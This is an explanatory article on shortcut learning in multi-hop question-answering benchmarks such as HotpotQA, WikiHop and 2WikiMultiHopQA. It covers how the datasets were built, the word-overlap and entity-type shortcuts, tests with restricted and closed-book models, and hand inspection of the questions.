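# Shortcut learning in multi-hop question-answering benchmarks: word overlap, entity types and debiased test sets

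## Multi-hop questions, the datasets that ask them, and two shortcuts

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions written to require combining facts from two or more paragraphs. Researchers in natural language processing use it to test whether a system can connect the things it reads, which is harder than finding one sentence that resembles the question. For example, "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" involves two steps, called hops. The first is identifying the singer as Thom Yorke from one paragraph, and the second is finding his date of birth in another.

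That definition depends on the writer's intention, and a correct answer does not prove that the system reasoned as intended. Sometimes a dataset contains a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right answer without the intended reasoning, and a system learns that in training instead. Two shortcuts recur in research on multi-hop datasets. With the word-overlap shortcut, a system finds the answer by matching words in the question with words near the answer. With the entity-type shortcut, it finds the answer because only one candidate in the text is of the right type, such as the only date or the only animal.

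Multi-hop question answering is hard to define in a way that excludes shortcuts. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out that the word "hop" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean a step between documents or a step between sections of one long document. Their formal definition starts from a question *q* and its context *C*, the set of texts that come with it. The correct output is *a* if some subset *P* of *C*, with more than one member, entails that *a* answers *q*. Mavi and colleagues require more than one member in order to rule out single-hop questions. Taken literally, the requirement doesn't rule them out, because if one paragraph entails the answer, then that paragraph plus any other paragraph entails it too. The definition would also have to require that no single member of *C* is enough. Shortcuts would still be possible,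 because a reader can often pick out the right answer from a paragraph that does not prove it.

### How researchers built three datasets

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built WikiHop automatically from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of item, property and value. Each WikiHop question is a triple with its last slot empty, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), and comes with a list of candidate answers. To assemble the context, a program starts at the article about the item and follows hyperlinks, through chains of at most three documents, towards entities that could fill the slot. It uses only the first paragraph of each article. Welbl and colleagues dropped every fact whose answer appeared in the item's own article. In the example, the paragraph about the gardens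 places them in Mumbai, and the paragraph about Mumbai places the city in India. A paragraph about the Arabian Sea adds Pakistan, Iran and Somalia as candidates. WikiHop has 51,318 questions, with an average of 13.7 documents and 19.8 candidates per question in the training set.

The wrong countries are included on purpose, because without them a model could answer by naming the only country in the text. The entity-type shortcut was therefore already a known danger in 2017. Welbl and colleagues also found a shortcut that their own method had created. Some documents were strongly associated with one answer. If the article about London was in the context, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A simple rule that counted such pairings reached 74.6% accuracy. The researchers then discarded questions with any document-candidate pair that had occurred more than 20 times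 with that candidate as the answer. After filtering, the rule scored 36.7%, but the training set had shrunk from 527,773 questions to 43,738.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) created HotpotQA. They thought that questions made from a database could only cover the relations in that database, so they paid crowd workers to write questions in ordinary English. The dataset has 112,779 questions of two main kinds.

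In a bridge question, one paragraph identifies an entity that the question doesn't name, and another gives the answer about it. The entity is called the bridge entity, and in the Radiohead example it is Thom Yorke. To find suitable pairs of paragraphs, Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. When article A links to article B, the subject of B can usually serve as the bridge. But country pages get links from articles that have little in common with them, and few crowd workers can write a sensible question about the IPv4 internet protocol, so the researchers restricted B to pages they had picked by hand. A worker then saw the two paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supplied the facts. These two paragraphs are called the question's supporting paragraphs.

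The other kind is the comparison question, which compares a property of two named entities, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Here the worker saw two paragraphs about entities from the same list, one of 42 that the researchers had compiled. Some comparison questions take yes or no as an answer. Yang and colleagues wanted these because a question like "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article about Iron Maiden alone, while asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires the reader to look at both.

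Yang and colleagues also tried to keep easy questions out of the test. They sampled questions from their most productive crowd workers, and if a worker's questions mostly needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into an "easy" training set of 18,089. They moved another 56,814 questions into training because a 2018 model answered them correctly and confidently. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from the remaining questions. This process selects questions that were hard for a 2018 model, which do not necessarily need two hops.

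HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system gets ten paragraphs in random order, made up of the two supporting paragraphs needed to answer the question and eight distractors. In the open-domain or "full wiki" setting, the system gets the first paragraph of every Wikipedia article, more than five million paragraphs, and has to find the relevant ones itself.

Once a question existed, the researchers used it as a search query over Wikipedia and took the eight most similar paragraphs as distractors. They measured similarity with bigram tf-idf, which scores shared words and word pairs and gives rare ones more weight. The crowd workers never saw these eight paragraphs, so they could check that a question drew on two paragraphs, but not whether one of those two would stand out among the distractors. As Jiang and Bansal (2019) observe in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, this means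 there is no guarantee that both supporting paragraphs are necessary when all ten are given. A distractor might happen to contain the whole answer, though Jiang and Bansal found no such case. In some cases, however, the distractors contain nothing that competes with the answer.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) knew of this problem when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA, which they introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They went back to automatic construction, filling question templates with Wikidata facts and using Wikipedia summaries as the paragraphs. The dataset has 192,606 questions of four types.

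| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 57,989 | Which of two people was born first? |
| Compositional | 86,979 | Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*? |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather? |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Which of two films has the director who was born first? |

Compositional and inference questions are both bridge questions, but an inference question names a single relation, such as "maternal grandfather", and the reader has to know that this means a mother's father. Ho and colleagues used 28 such logical rules. For each bridge question, a program checked that the first paragraph mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second paragraph mentioned the answer. For comparison questions, they discarded templates whose questions could always or sometimes be answered from one paragraph.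 They took this classification from *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019). Its example of the "sometimes" case is a question about whether two titles are both magazines. If the first is not a magazine, the answer is no and the second paragraph is unnecessary.

Each question comes with ten paragraphs, as in HotpotQA, but Ho and colleagues chose the distractors in two steps. They retrieved the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question by tf-idf, then picked from these by entity type, so that a question about a film director would have other people in its context. They also ran a single-hop model over the whole dataset and put the 154,878 questions it solved, four-fifths of the total, into the training data. Some of its correct answers must be luck, since 31.2% of the answers in the dataset are yes or no. The development and test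 sets, with 12,576 questions each, come from the remaining fifth.

### One example of each shortcut

One HotpotQA question asks what the father of the Danish footballer Kasper Schmeichel was "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992". The IFFHS is a federation that compiles football history and statistics. The question is meant to require two hops, in which the reader learns from the paragraph about Kasper that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and then from the paragraph about Peter that the IFFHS voted him World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992. But Jiang and Bansal show that a reader can skip the first hop and simply look for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" in the context. Only one passage has all three next to an honour, which is the right answer, because no distractor describes anyone else the IFFHS voted for an honour that year.

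The entity-type example, from Min and colleagues, concerns a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. The question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the reserve protects. One supporting paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Word matching doesn't help much, because the question and the bonobo paragraph share few words. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader who has never heard of Lomako can go straight to it and copy the former name.

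The other eight paragraphs describe a quarry reserve in northern France, a Provençal commune with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and several parks, reserves and islets in the French Caribbean. The rare words in the question are "Réserve Naturelle", so a search by word similarity returned nature reserves. These are good decoys for the first hop, because a reader looking for the right reserve has many wrong ones to choose from. But they don't make the second hop, where the answer is, any harder, and a reader who starts there doesn't need the first.

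Replacing one of the Caribbean islets with a paragraph about another animal that used to have a different name turns the question into a real two-hop question without changing its wording. Similarly, a paragraph about another player whom the IFFHS voted something in 1992 would force the reader to find out who Kasper's father is. Jiang and Bansal wrote a program that adds paragraphs of this kind, and the model they tested then answered "IFFHS World's Best Defender", an honour from the invented paragraph. Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on both the question and its context. Min and colleagues likewise call multi-hop reasoning a characteristic of both the question and the evidence. A claim that a question needs two hops should therefore specify which paragraphs come with it, and any estimate of how many HotpotQA questions need only one hop is an estimate for a particular set of distractors.

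Better distractors cannot fix the question about Iron Maiden, AC/DC and the UK, because one article answers it regardless of which other paragraphs are supplied. A bigger context helps with the bonobo question but creates another problem. In the open-domain setting, the bonobo no longer stands out because Wikipedia describes many other animals. But Min and colleagues found that their search then failed to retrieve the bonobo paragraph, because the word "bonobo" does not occur in the question. A low score in that setting may therefore reflect poor searching as much as poor reasoning.

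### Exact match and F1

Most of this research reports two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of predicted answers that are identical to the reference answer after normalisation, typically by converting both to lower case and deleting punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the fraction of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and recall *R* is the fraction of the reference words that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), averaged over all questions.

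The wrong answer to the Schmeichel question shows what this does in practice. The prediction "IFFHS World's Best Defender" has four words and the reference "World's Best Goalkeeper" has three. They share two, "World's" and "Best". Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and

F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.67) / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57.

EM is correctly zero, but F1 gives more than half marks to the wrong honour. EM, however, can be too strict. "World's Best Goalkeeper of 1992" is correct but gets an EM of zero and an F1 of 0.75. An F1 of 60 on a dataset therefore does not mean that the system got 60% of the questions right, and a shortcut that leads to the wrong paragraph can still earn points if the wording there is similar.

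Neither score depends on how the system reached its answer. Yang and colleagues tried to address this with a joint score that also requires the system to name the sentences that support its answer. They multiply the precision on the answer by the precision on the sentences, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the two products. Suppose a question has one supporting sentence in each of two paragraphs, and a system gives the right answer but names only the second sentence. Its answer F1 is 1, but its joint precision is 1 and its joint recall is 0.5, so its joint F1 is 0.67.

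### The datasets in 2026

Researchers still use HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, usually together with MuSiQue, a later dataset designed to leave fewer shortcuts. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) lists all three as standard benchmarks, and *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports 73.8 EM and 81.5 F1 on HotpotQA. The margins between systems are often narrow. In *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026), a new retrieval method reaches 51.8 EM and 68.80 F1 on HotpotQA, against 49.8 and 66.45 for the best competing method. With a gap of two EM points, a modest number of questions with shortcuts could change the ranking.

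Many current systems now search for their evidence instead of being given ten paragraphs. *SAG* (2026), for example, tests 1,000 questions per dataset and pools their supporting paragraphs and distractors, which gives 9,811 passages for HotpotQA and 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. A pool of that size would probably contain other animals besides the bonobo, but the word-overlap shortcut may well survive, since a search for "IFFHS 1992" could still lead directly to Peter Schmeichel. Scoring varies too. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* replaces EM and F1 with a check on whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, plus a language model's judgment. Scores from these different set-ups are not comparable with each other or with the ten-paragraph results of 2018 to 2020.

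Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT²PO*, trained language models to answer questions with a search engine and counted how many rounds of searching each question took. Nearly every question in the multi-hop datasets took at least two rounds, whereas 43.5% of single-hop questions took one. This is only weak evidence that multi-hop questions need several hops when the evidence is not already provided, because a system that has learned to search twice may do so even when one search would have been enough.

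## What models score when part of the text is withheld

Researchers can test whether a dataset requires multi-hop reasoning by running a model that can't do any. They either withhold part of the text or build the model to process each paragraph separately. If every question depended on two paragraphs, such a model could only guess. If it does much better than guessing, many of the questions must be answerable without multi-hop reasoning.

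A model's accuracy includes questions it guessed correctly. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, and a random pick is right with probability *c*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, which gives *s* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Models often guess better than chance because they can narrow the choice to a few plausible candidates. The formula counts the extra correct guesses as solved questions, so it tends to overestimate *s*.

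### Reading one sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested WikiHop and HotpotQA with a model that scores every sentence separately. A neural network turns the question into a vector *h*<sub>q</sub> and sentence *i* into a vector *h*<sub>i</sub>. The score of the sentence is

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> *W* *h*<sub>q</sub>,

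where *W* is a matrix of weights learned in training. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The sentences compete for the highest score, but the words of one never change the score *S*<sub>i</sub> of another. The model doesn't have to produce the answer. It only has to pick a sentence that contains it.

A stronger version of the model used a component from the reading-comprehension system BiDAF to compare individual words in the question with those in the sentence. For comparison, Chen and Durrett also ran both versions on SQuAD, a dataset in which few questions need more than one hop. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen sentence contained the answer.

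| Method | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |
| Simple sentence model | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
| Sentence model with BiDAF component | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |

With the correction for random picks, the best results come to about 64% of WikiHop and 55% of HotpotQA.

Chen and Durrett give the example of a HotpotQA question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group, then to the city. But the context contains the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats most of the question. As in the Schmeichel question, a model can use word overlap to pick this sentence without ever linking the family to the company.

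Chen and Durrett acknowledge that finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. In a minority of HotpotQA cases, the sentence contains several plausible answers, and the reader needs other text to choose between them. The percentages therefore overestimate how many questions can be answered from a single sentence.

Other features of the test lower the scores. A sentence that begins with "He" or "It" doesn't identify its subject, so the model may miss the answer even when the question needs only one paragraph. Scores also depend on the strength of the model, as when adding the BiDAF component raised the HotpotQA result from 45.4% to 57.2% on the same questions, and these were small networks by 2026 standards. A restricted model may score low only because it is weak, so a low score is poor evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

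### Choosing an answer without any passage

Chen and Durrett then tested a model on WikiHop without any of the documents. It scored each candidate answer against the question alone, chose the highest, and was right 59.7% of the time. Coref-GRU, a 2018 system that had the documents, scored 56.0%. The best published system in their comparison, Entity-GCN, scored 64.8%, only about five points more than the model with no documents.

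Chen and Durrett suggest that the model filters candidates by type. In one WikiHop question about the employer of someone called Navarro, only one candidate, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, could be an employer. WikiHop's creators had tried to prevent this by including wrong candidates of the right type, but this question has none. The model may also have learned other correlations between questions and answers that the training and test data share. Chen and Durrett did not separate the two explanations.

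HotpotQA has no candidate lists, so researchers made them by adding nine entities, drawn at random from the paragraphs, to each correct answer. A model given no passages chose the correct answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models given the passages scored 70.0% and 68.8%.

This result reflects the random options more than HotpotQA itself. If a question asks for a city and the other nine options are mostly people and films, a model hardly needs the passages. When Chen and Durrett added more random options, all the scores fell, but the model without passages stayed close to the others. They also trained a model to mark the answer in the text and restricted it to the ten options only after training. It reached 76.0%, so the passages do help when the training makes a model use them. They advised preferring datasets in which the system must find the answer in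 the text, and running a no-passage model on any dataset that offers options.

### Single-paragraph BERT

The best-known restricted model for HotpotQA is the single-paragraph BERT model that Min and colleagues built in 2019. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Researchers can train it for a particular task.

1. It takes the question and one of the ten paragraphs, joined into a single sequence with a marker between them.
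2. BERT converts the sequence into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word.
3. A classifier combines the vectors into four numbers, *y*<sub>span</sub>, *y*<sub>yes</sub>, *y*<sub>no</sub> and *y*<sub>empty</sub>. They indicate whether the answer is a stretch of the paragraph, is "yes", is "no", or is missing from this paragraph.
4. Another part of the model estimates, for each position, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It selects the stretch for which the product of the two is highest.
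5. The model repeats these steps for the other nine paragraphs and takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest *y*<sub>empty</sub>. The largest of the other three numbers decides whether that answer is the selected stretch, "yes" or "no".

During training, the target for *y*<sub>empty</sub> is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for all the others. The model processes each paragraph separately and compares the ten values of *y*<sub>empty</sub> only in the last step. It therefore cannot learn from the paragraph about the Lomako reserve that the animal is the bonobo and then use that name to look for another paragraph. But the bonobo paragraph mentions an animal's former name, so the model can give it the lowest *y*<sub>empty</sub> and answer the question.

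The model, which couldn't combine paragraphs, scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's development set in the ten-paragraph setting. In March 2019 the best system on the public leaderboard, BERT Plus, had 69.76, and DFGN, a multi-hop system that also used BERT, had 68.49. The leaderboard used the hidden test set, but this probably matters little, since the BiDAF baseline scored almost the same on both sets (58.28 and 58.99). Systems designed to combine paragraphs were therefore less than three points ahead of the model.

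A score from a restricted model shows that a shortcut exists in the data, but it doesn't show whether BERT Plus or DFGN used it. A system with access to all ten paragraphs might identify Kasper Schmeichel's father before looking for the father's honour, and it would get the same mark as a system that only matched "IFFHS" and "1992". Two systems with similar totals may also succeed on different questions. To learn whether an unrestricted model depends on the shortcut, researchers have to change its input, for example by adding misleading documents or, as in the later DiRe probe, by removing supporting paragraphs.

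F1 gives partial credit and some correct answers are luck, so a score of 67.08 F1 does not mean that two-thirds of the questions need only one paragraph. Comparison questions show how much luck can contribute. Min and colleagues used rules to identify those that always need both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The model scored 54.46 F1 on these, close to what a coin toss would give, and 70.54 on comparison questions that one paragraph can settle. The lower score on questions that need both paragraphs shows that the restriction works as intended. Min and colleagues also note that a single-hop model could do well on bridge questions by guessing between two or three answers of the right type, but they did not evaluate this strategy.

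#### Five words of the question

Min and colleagues next cut each question to at most five words, starting from the question word. Saku Sugawara and colleagues had tried this method on other datasets in 2018. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which doesn't mention an animal or a reserve. In the Oberoi question the question word comes near the end, so only "what city?" remains.

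Single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.13 F1 when given only five words of the question, about 15 points less than with the whole question. Shortening the question removes most of the word overlap but usually leaves the type of answer, so the result suggests that the entity-type shortcut accounts for much of the model's success. It isn't proof, because the model may also benefit from position bias, a tendency for answers to lie in a predictable place such as the first sentence of a paragraph. The five words can also contain more than the answer type. For example, "former name" closely matches "formerly called" in the bonobo paragraph.

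#### From ten paragraphs to all of Wikipedia

In the open-domain setting, where the system has to search Wikipedia for its evidence, single-paragraph BERT scored only about 38 F1. The gap to the best multi-hop system, Cognitive Graph at 48.87 F1, was much larger here. Min and colleagues then varied the evidence to find out why single-paragraph BERT scored so low.

| Evidence given to single-paragraph BERT | F1 |
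|---|---|
| The usual ten paragraphs | 67.08 |
| 500 paragraphs found by search, plus the two supporting paragraphs | 53.12 |
| 500 paragraphs found by search | 39.12 |
| 10 paragraphs found by search | 38.40 |

The drop in F1 from 67.08 to 53.12 is roughly the effect of adding distractor paragraphs, since both supporting paragraphs are present in each case. The further drop to 39.12 comes from supporting paragraphs that the search missed, so search failures account for about half of the total loss. Even with about 500 distractors, a model that reads one paragraph at a time still scores an F1 of 53. Min and colleagues conclude that adding distractors is not enough, and then try distractors chosen to fool the model.

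### The same test on 2WikiMultiHopQA

In 2020, Ho and colleagues ran a similar single-hop BERT model on their own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. It scored 55.9 F1, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. They took the 8.7-point difference as a sign that many of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions require multi-hop reasoning.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Ho and colleagues had already used a single-hop model to sort the dataset. That model averaged 86.7 F1 in cross-validation, where each part of the data is used in turn to test a model trained on the rest. If the score of 55.9 comes from the development or test questions, as such scores normally do, it covers only questions that a single-hop model had already failed on. Over the whole dataset, single-hop reading worked better than it did on HotpotQA. The filtering made the test harder, but about 92% of the training questions have single-hop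 solutions, and a system trained on them may well learn to answer that way.

A lower score can also mean that a dataset is harder for other reasons. Ho and colleagues also tested the multi-hop baseline from the HotpotQA paper on both datasets, and its answer F1 fell 17.6 points, from 58.54 on HotpotQA to 40.95 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The single-hop model lost about half as much, 8.7 points. If the datasets differed only in how much they require combining paragraphs, the model that can combine them should have lost less. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two models differ in other ways and only one uses BERT. Still, the multi-hop model's larger loss makes it hard to treat the 8.7 points as a measure of multi-hop reasoning.

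### Language models without the passages

In 2019, a model without the passages had little to use except the wording of the question and any answer options. Current language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including Wikipedia, the source of all three datasets in this part. These models can often answer without passages or options, which researchers call "closed-book" answering.

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in this way. *PRISMA* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating question-answering agents, includes closed-book scores for six models on 500 questions from each dataset. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) used 1,000 questions per dataset to check how much of its search method's performance came from the model's memory. The table shows some of the exact-match scores from these three papers, in per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

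| Model | Source | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fang and colleagues | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Fang and colleagues | 37 | 30 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | *PRISMA* | 39.2 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *PRISMA* | 38.4 | 28.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | *PRISMA* | 27.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | *PRISMA* | 13.4 | 28.6 | 2.0 |
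| GPT-4o-mini | Kim and colleagues | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | Kim and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 25.0 |

The larger models answer between a quarter and two-fifths of HotpotQA correctly with no text. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.3 EM on HotpotQA when given the top five paragraphs from a single search, about twice its closed-book score. On MuSiQue it scored 32.8 with the search and 13.1 without. MuSiQue is harder to answer from memory in nearly every row. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because it is newer, and so less likely to be in the training data, and because its questions depend more closely on the context.

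The scores vary widely with the set-up. GPT-5 gets 25.0 on MuSiQue in one study and 9.8 in another. In *ROZA Graphs* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered none of 50 MuSiQue questions correctly without passages, but about 70% with them. The prompt is a more likely explanation for the zero than chance, because a model with a true accuracy of 10% would miss all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. A model that declines to answer when unsure will score far below one that always guesses. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) therefore reports closed-book results under both a "no-guess" and a "best-guess" prompt. *ROZA Graphs* treats its zero as confirmation that the model does not recall multi-hop answers, but 50 questions under a single prompt can't establish that.

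Guessing matters most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a closed-book score mostly reflects how a model responds when it is unsure. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 51% of the dataset, and they usually have two possible answers. A model that guessed at random on these and failed on everything else would score about 25 EM, if the sample has the same mix of questions. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the table, scores 28.6, although it is unlikely to recall more about films and their directors than GPT-5 does. GPT-5 scores only 6.4, which suggests that it often declined to choose or worded its answers differently from the reference. Its F1 of 20.5 points to wording as part of the problem.

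### Telling memory from shortcuts

Answering from memory differs from the word-overlap and entity-type shortcuts, which find the answer in the supplied text, because a closed-book model has no text. *From Crawled to Published* found that, on HotpotQA questions, most of a full search system's correctness was available without any search, and linked this to the known weakness that many of the questions need only one hop. But a question that needs two hops in the text may still be easy to answer from memory, such as one asking for the birth date of Radiohead's singer. A question with an obvious shortcut in its ten paragraphs may also be about a nature reserve that the model can't recall.

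Fang and colleagues call correct closed-book answers a sign of leakage, meaning that the model has memorised benchmark data. But a model could also recall two separate facts from Wikipedia and combine them, which is a kind of multi-hop reasoning, though not the reading that the benchmark is supposed to test. Models can also combine recall with search. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the later steps of a question as search queries, it frequently supplied bridge entities that the search had never returned, so it was recalling the first hop and looking up only the second. They kept the older GPT-4o-mini in their main experiments because a stronger model's accuracy is a weaker measure of how well the search works.

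Memory and shortcuts are harder to separate once the passages are restored. Fang and colleagues tried to do so by changing the question to contradict the original, but not the passages, and counting how often the model still gave the original answer. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku did so in 40% of cases, GPT-4o in 18% and DeepSeek-V3 in 13%. They interpret this as reliance on memory, but a model that had never encountered the facts would also give the original answer if it used the entity-type shortcut, because the context still contains only one candidate of the right type.

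Their test with paraphrased questions has a similar problem. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% on the original questions to 57% on the paraphrases. Memorised test questions could explain the fall, but so could the word-overlap shortcut, since a paraphrase shares fewer words with the passage. Some models improved, including Phi-4, which rose from 63% to 80% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so part of the change in scores is probably noise.

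Changing the passages shows more clearly than withholding them whether a model answers from memory. Suppose the passages are edited so that the correct answer changes from "Dubai" to "Mars". A model that relies on memory still answers "Dubai" and is marked wrong, while a model that finds its answer in the text answers "Mars", whether it combines paragraphs or takes a shortcut. Fang and colleagues rewrote the key passages in this way for 71% of the HotpotQA questions they used, and DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped by 30%. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the new text, since they chose the rewrites that conflicted most with what the model would predict, and random replacements lowered performance less.

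Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, applied a related method to newer models. They first asked each model the HotpotQA questions without passages. For the questions it got right, they replaced the correct answer in the supporting text with a wrong one of the same type, then asked again with the edited text. When told to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer in about 21% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 22%. When the instructions allowed them to prefer their own knowledge, the rates were 11% and 12%.

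In nearly four cases out of five, these models did not adopt the edited answer even when told to follow the documents. They may still have used the text, since a model can detect a conflict and answer against the passage, or find the true answer elsewhere in the context. But on such questions, a correct answer with the original passages is weak evidence of reading, let alone of multi-hop reading. The smaller and search-trained models behaved differently. Search-R1, a model trained to answer by searching, adopted the wrong answer in more than half of the cases when told to trust the documents, so shortcuts in the text remain the greater concern for models like it.

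## What people find when they inspect the questions

A restricted model's score shows that a dataset has shortcuts, but not which features of the questions create them. Min and colleagues therefore also asked graduate students in natural language processing to answer 200 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set. One group had the usual ten paragraphs, and a different group had nine, without the supporting paragraph that identifies the bridge entity. On the bonobo question, a reader in the second group would have the bonobo paragraph and the eight distractors, but nothing to connect the bonobo with the Lomako reserve.

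The readers with ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, and those with nine scored 82.06.

The gap of 5.3 points is small, but 200 questions are too few to measure it precisely. F1 on a single question lies between 0 and 1, so for a mean score *m* the variance is at most *m*(1 − *m*). The standard errors of the two scores are therefore at most 2.3 and 2.7 points. If the scores were independent, the 95% margin on their difference would be about 7 points, and removing the paragraph could lower F1 by anything from zero to 12 points. Both groups answered the same questions, which should narrow the range, but differences in ability between the groups could widen it. Human scores on HotpotQA vary by more than 5 points even when no paragraph is missing. Yang and colleagues measured 91.40 F1 for their crowd workers on 1,000 questions, while Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, measured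 84.5 on 125.

A score of 82.06 does not mean that 82% of the questions need only one hop. Unlike single-paragraph BERT, a reader with nine paragraphs can compare them all and rule out candidates of the wrong type. Readers may also have guessed between two plausible answers or already known the answer.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on current models. They gave 300 HotpotQA questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, then deleted the supporting sentences from one paragraph at a time. Average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.7%. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text left accuracy at 81.5%, so the missing evidence caused the drop. But when a model had answered correctly before the deletion, it failed to do so afterwards in only 16.6% of cases.

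The models' memory probably explains much of this. The graduate students always had the paragraph containing the answer, whereas Tao and colleagues deleted each paragraph's supporting sentences in turn, including those with the answer. On a typical bridge question, a model that relied on those sentences would fail after at least one of the two deletions, giving a failure rate of at least 50%. The actual rate was far lower, so the models must often have recalled the answer or found it in text not marked as supporting. The result is therefore weaker evidence of shortcuts in the paragraphs than the 2019 study is.

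### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues then classified 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Class | Questions | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | The distractors describe other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35 | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position |
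| Redundant evidence | 26 | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company has one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| Single-hop as written | 8 | When did the band Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? | One sentence contains everything |
| Excluded | 4 | | The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous |

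In the weak-distractor class, most of the shortcuts were entity-type shortcuts. Altogether, 69 of the 100 questions needed only one hop.

This can be reconciled with the readers' 82.06 F1, although it looks low in comparison. The following estimates assume that the 200 questions had the same mix as the 96 left after the exclusions. If the readers with nine paragraphs answered every single-hop question perfectly, they would still have needed 36 F1 on the multi-hop questions to reach 82.06 overall. If they scored 87.37 on the single-hop questions, they would have needed about 68. Guessing between two universities would give about 50, so guesses and prior knowledge could account for the difference.

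The contrast is greater with the dataset's creators, Yang and colleagues, who inspected 100 questions in 2018 and judged 92% to be multi-hop, 6% answerable from one of the two supporting paragraphs, and 2% unanswerable. Their sample included 27 comparison questions, but the main difference is what they counted as multi-hop. One of their examples is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists Dave Parker among the Pirates' players, and the other gives his nickname. They counted this as multi-hop because the answer has to satisfy two conditions. But a reader who finds only one player called "The Cobra" can answer without checking his team, as with the founder of Kaiser Ventures.

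Questions that ask for an entity with two properties made up 15% of their sample, but 32% of the questions that their 2018 model answered correctly and confidently. One would expect this if checking one property is often enough, though such questions may also be easier for other reasons.

### Comparison questions

For comparison questions, Min and colleagues used rules instead of sorting by hand. A program finds the two entities and assigns the question to one of ten operations, partly from cue words such as "later" or "older". The operation determines the question's class. The last column gives the score of single-paragraph BERT.

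| Class | Share | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 45% | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 54.46 |
| Depends on the context | 36% | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 56.16 |
| Single-hop | 17% | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 70.54 |

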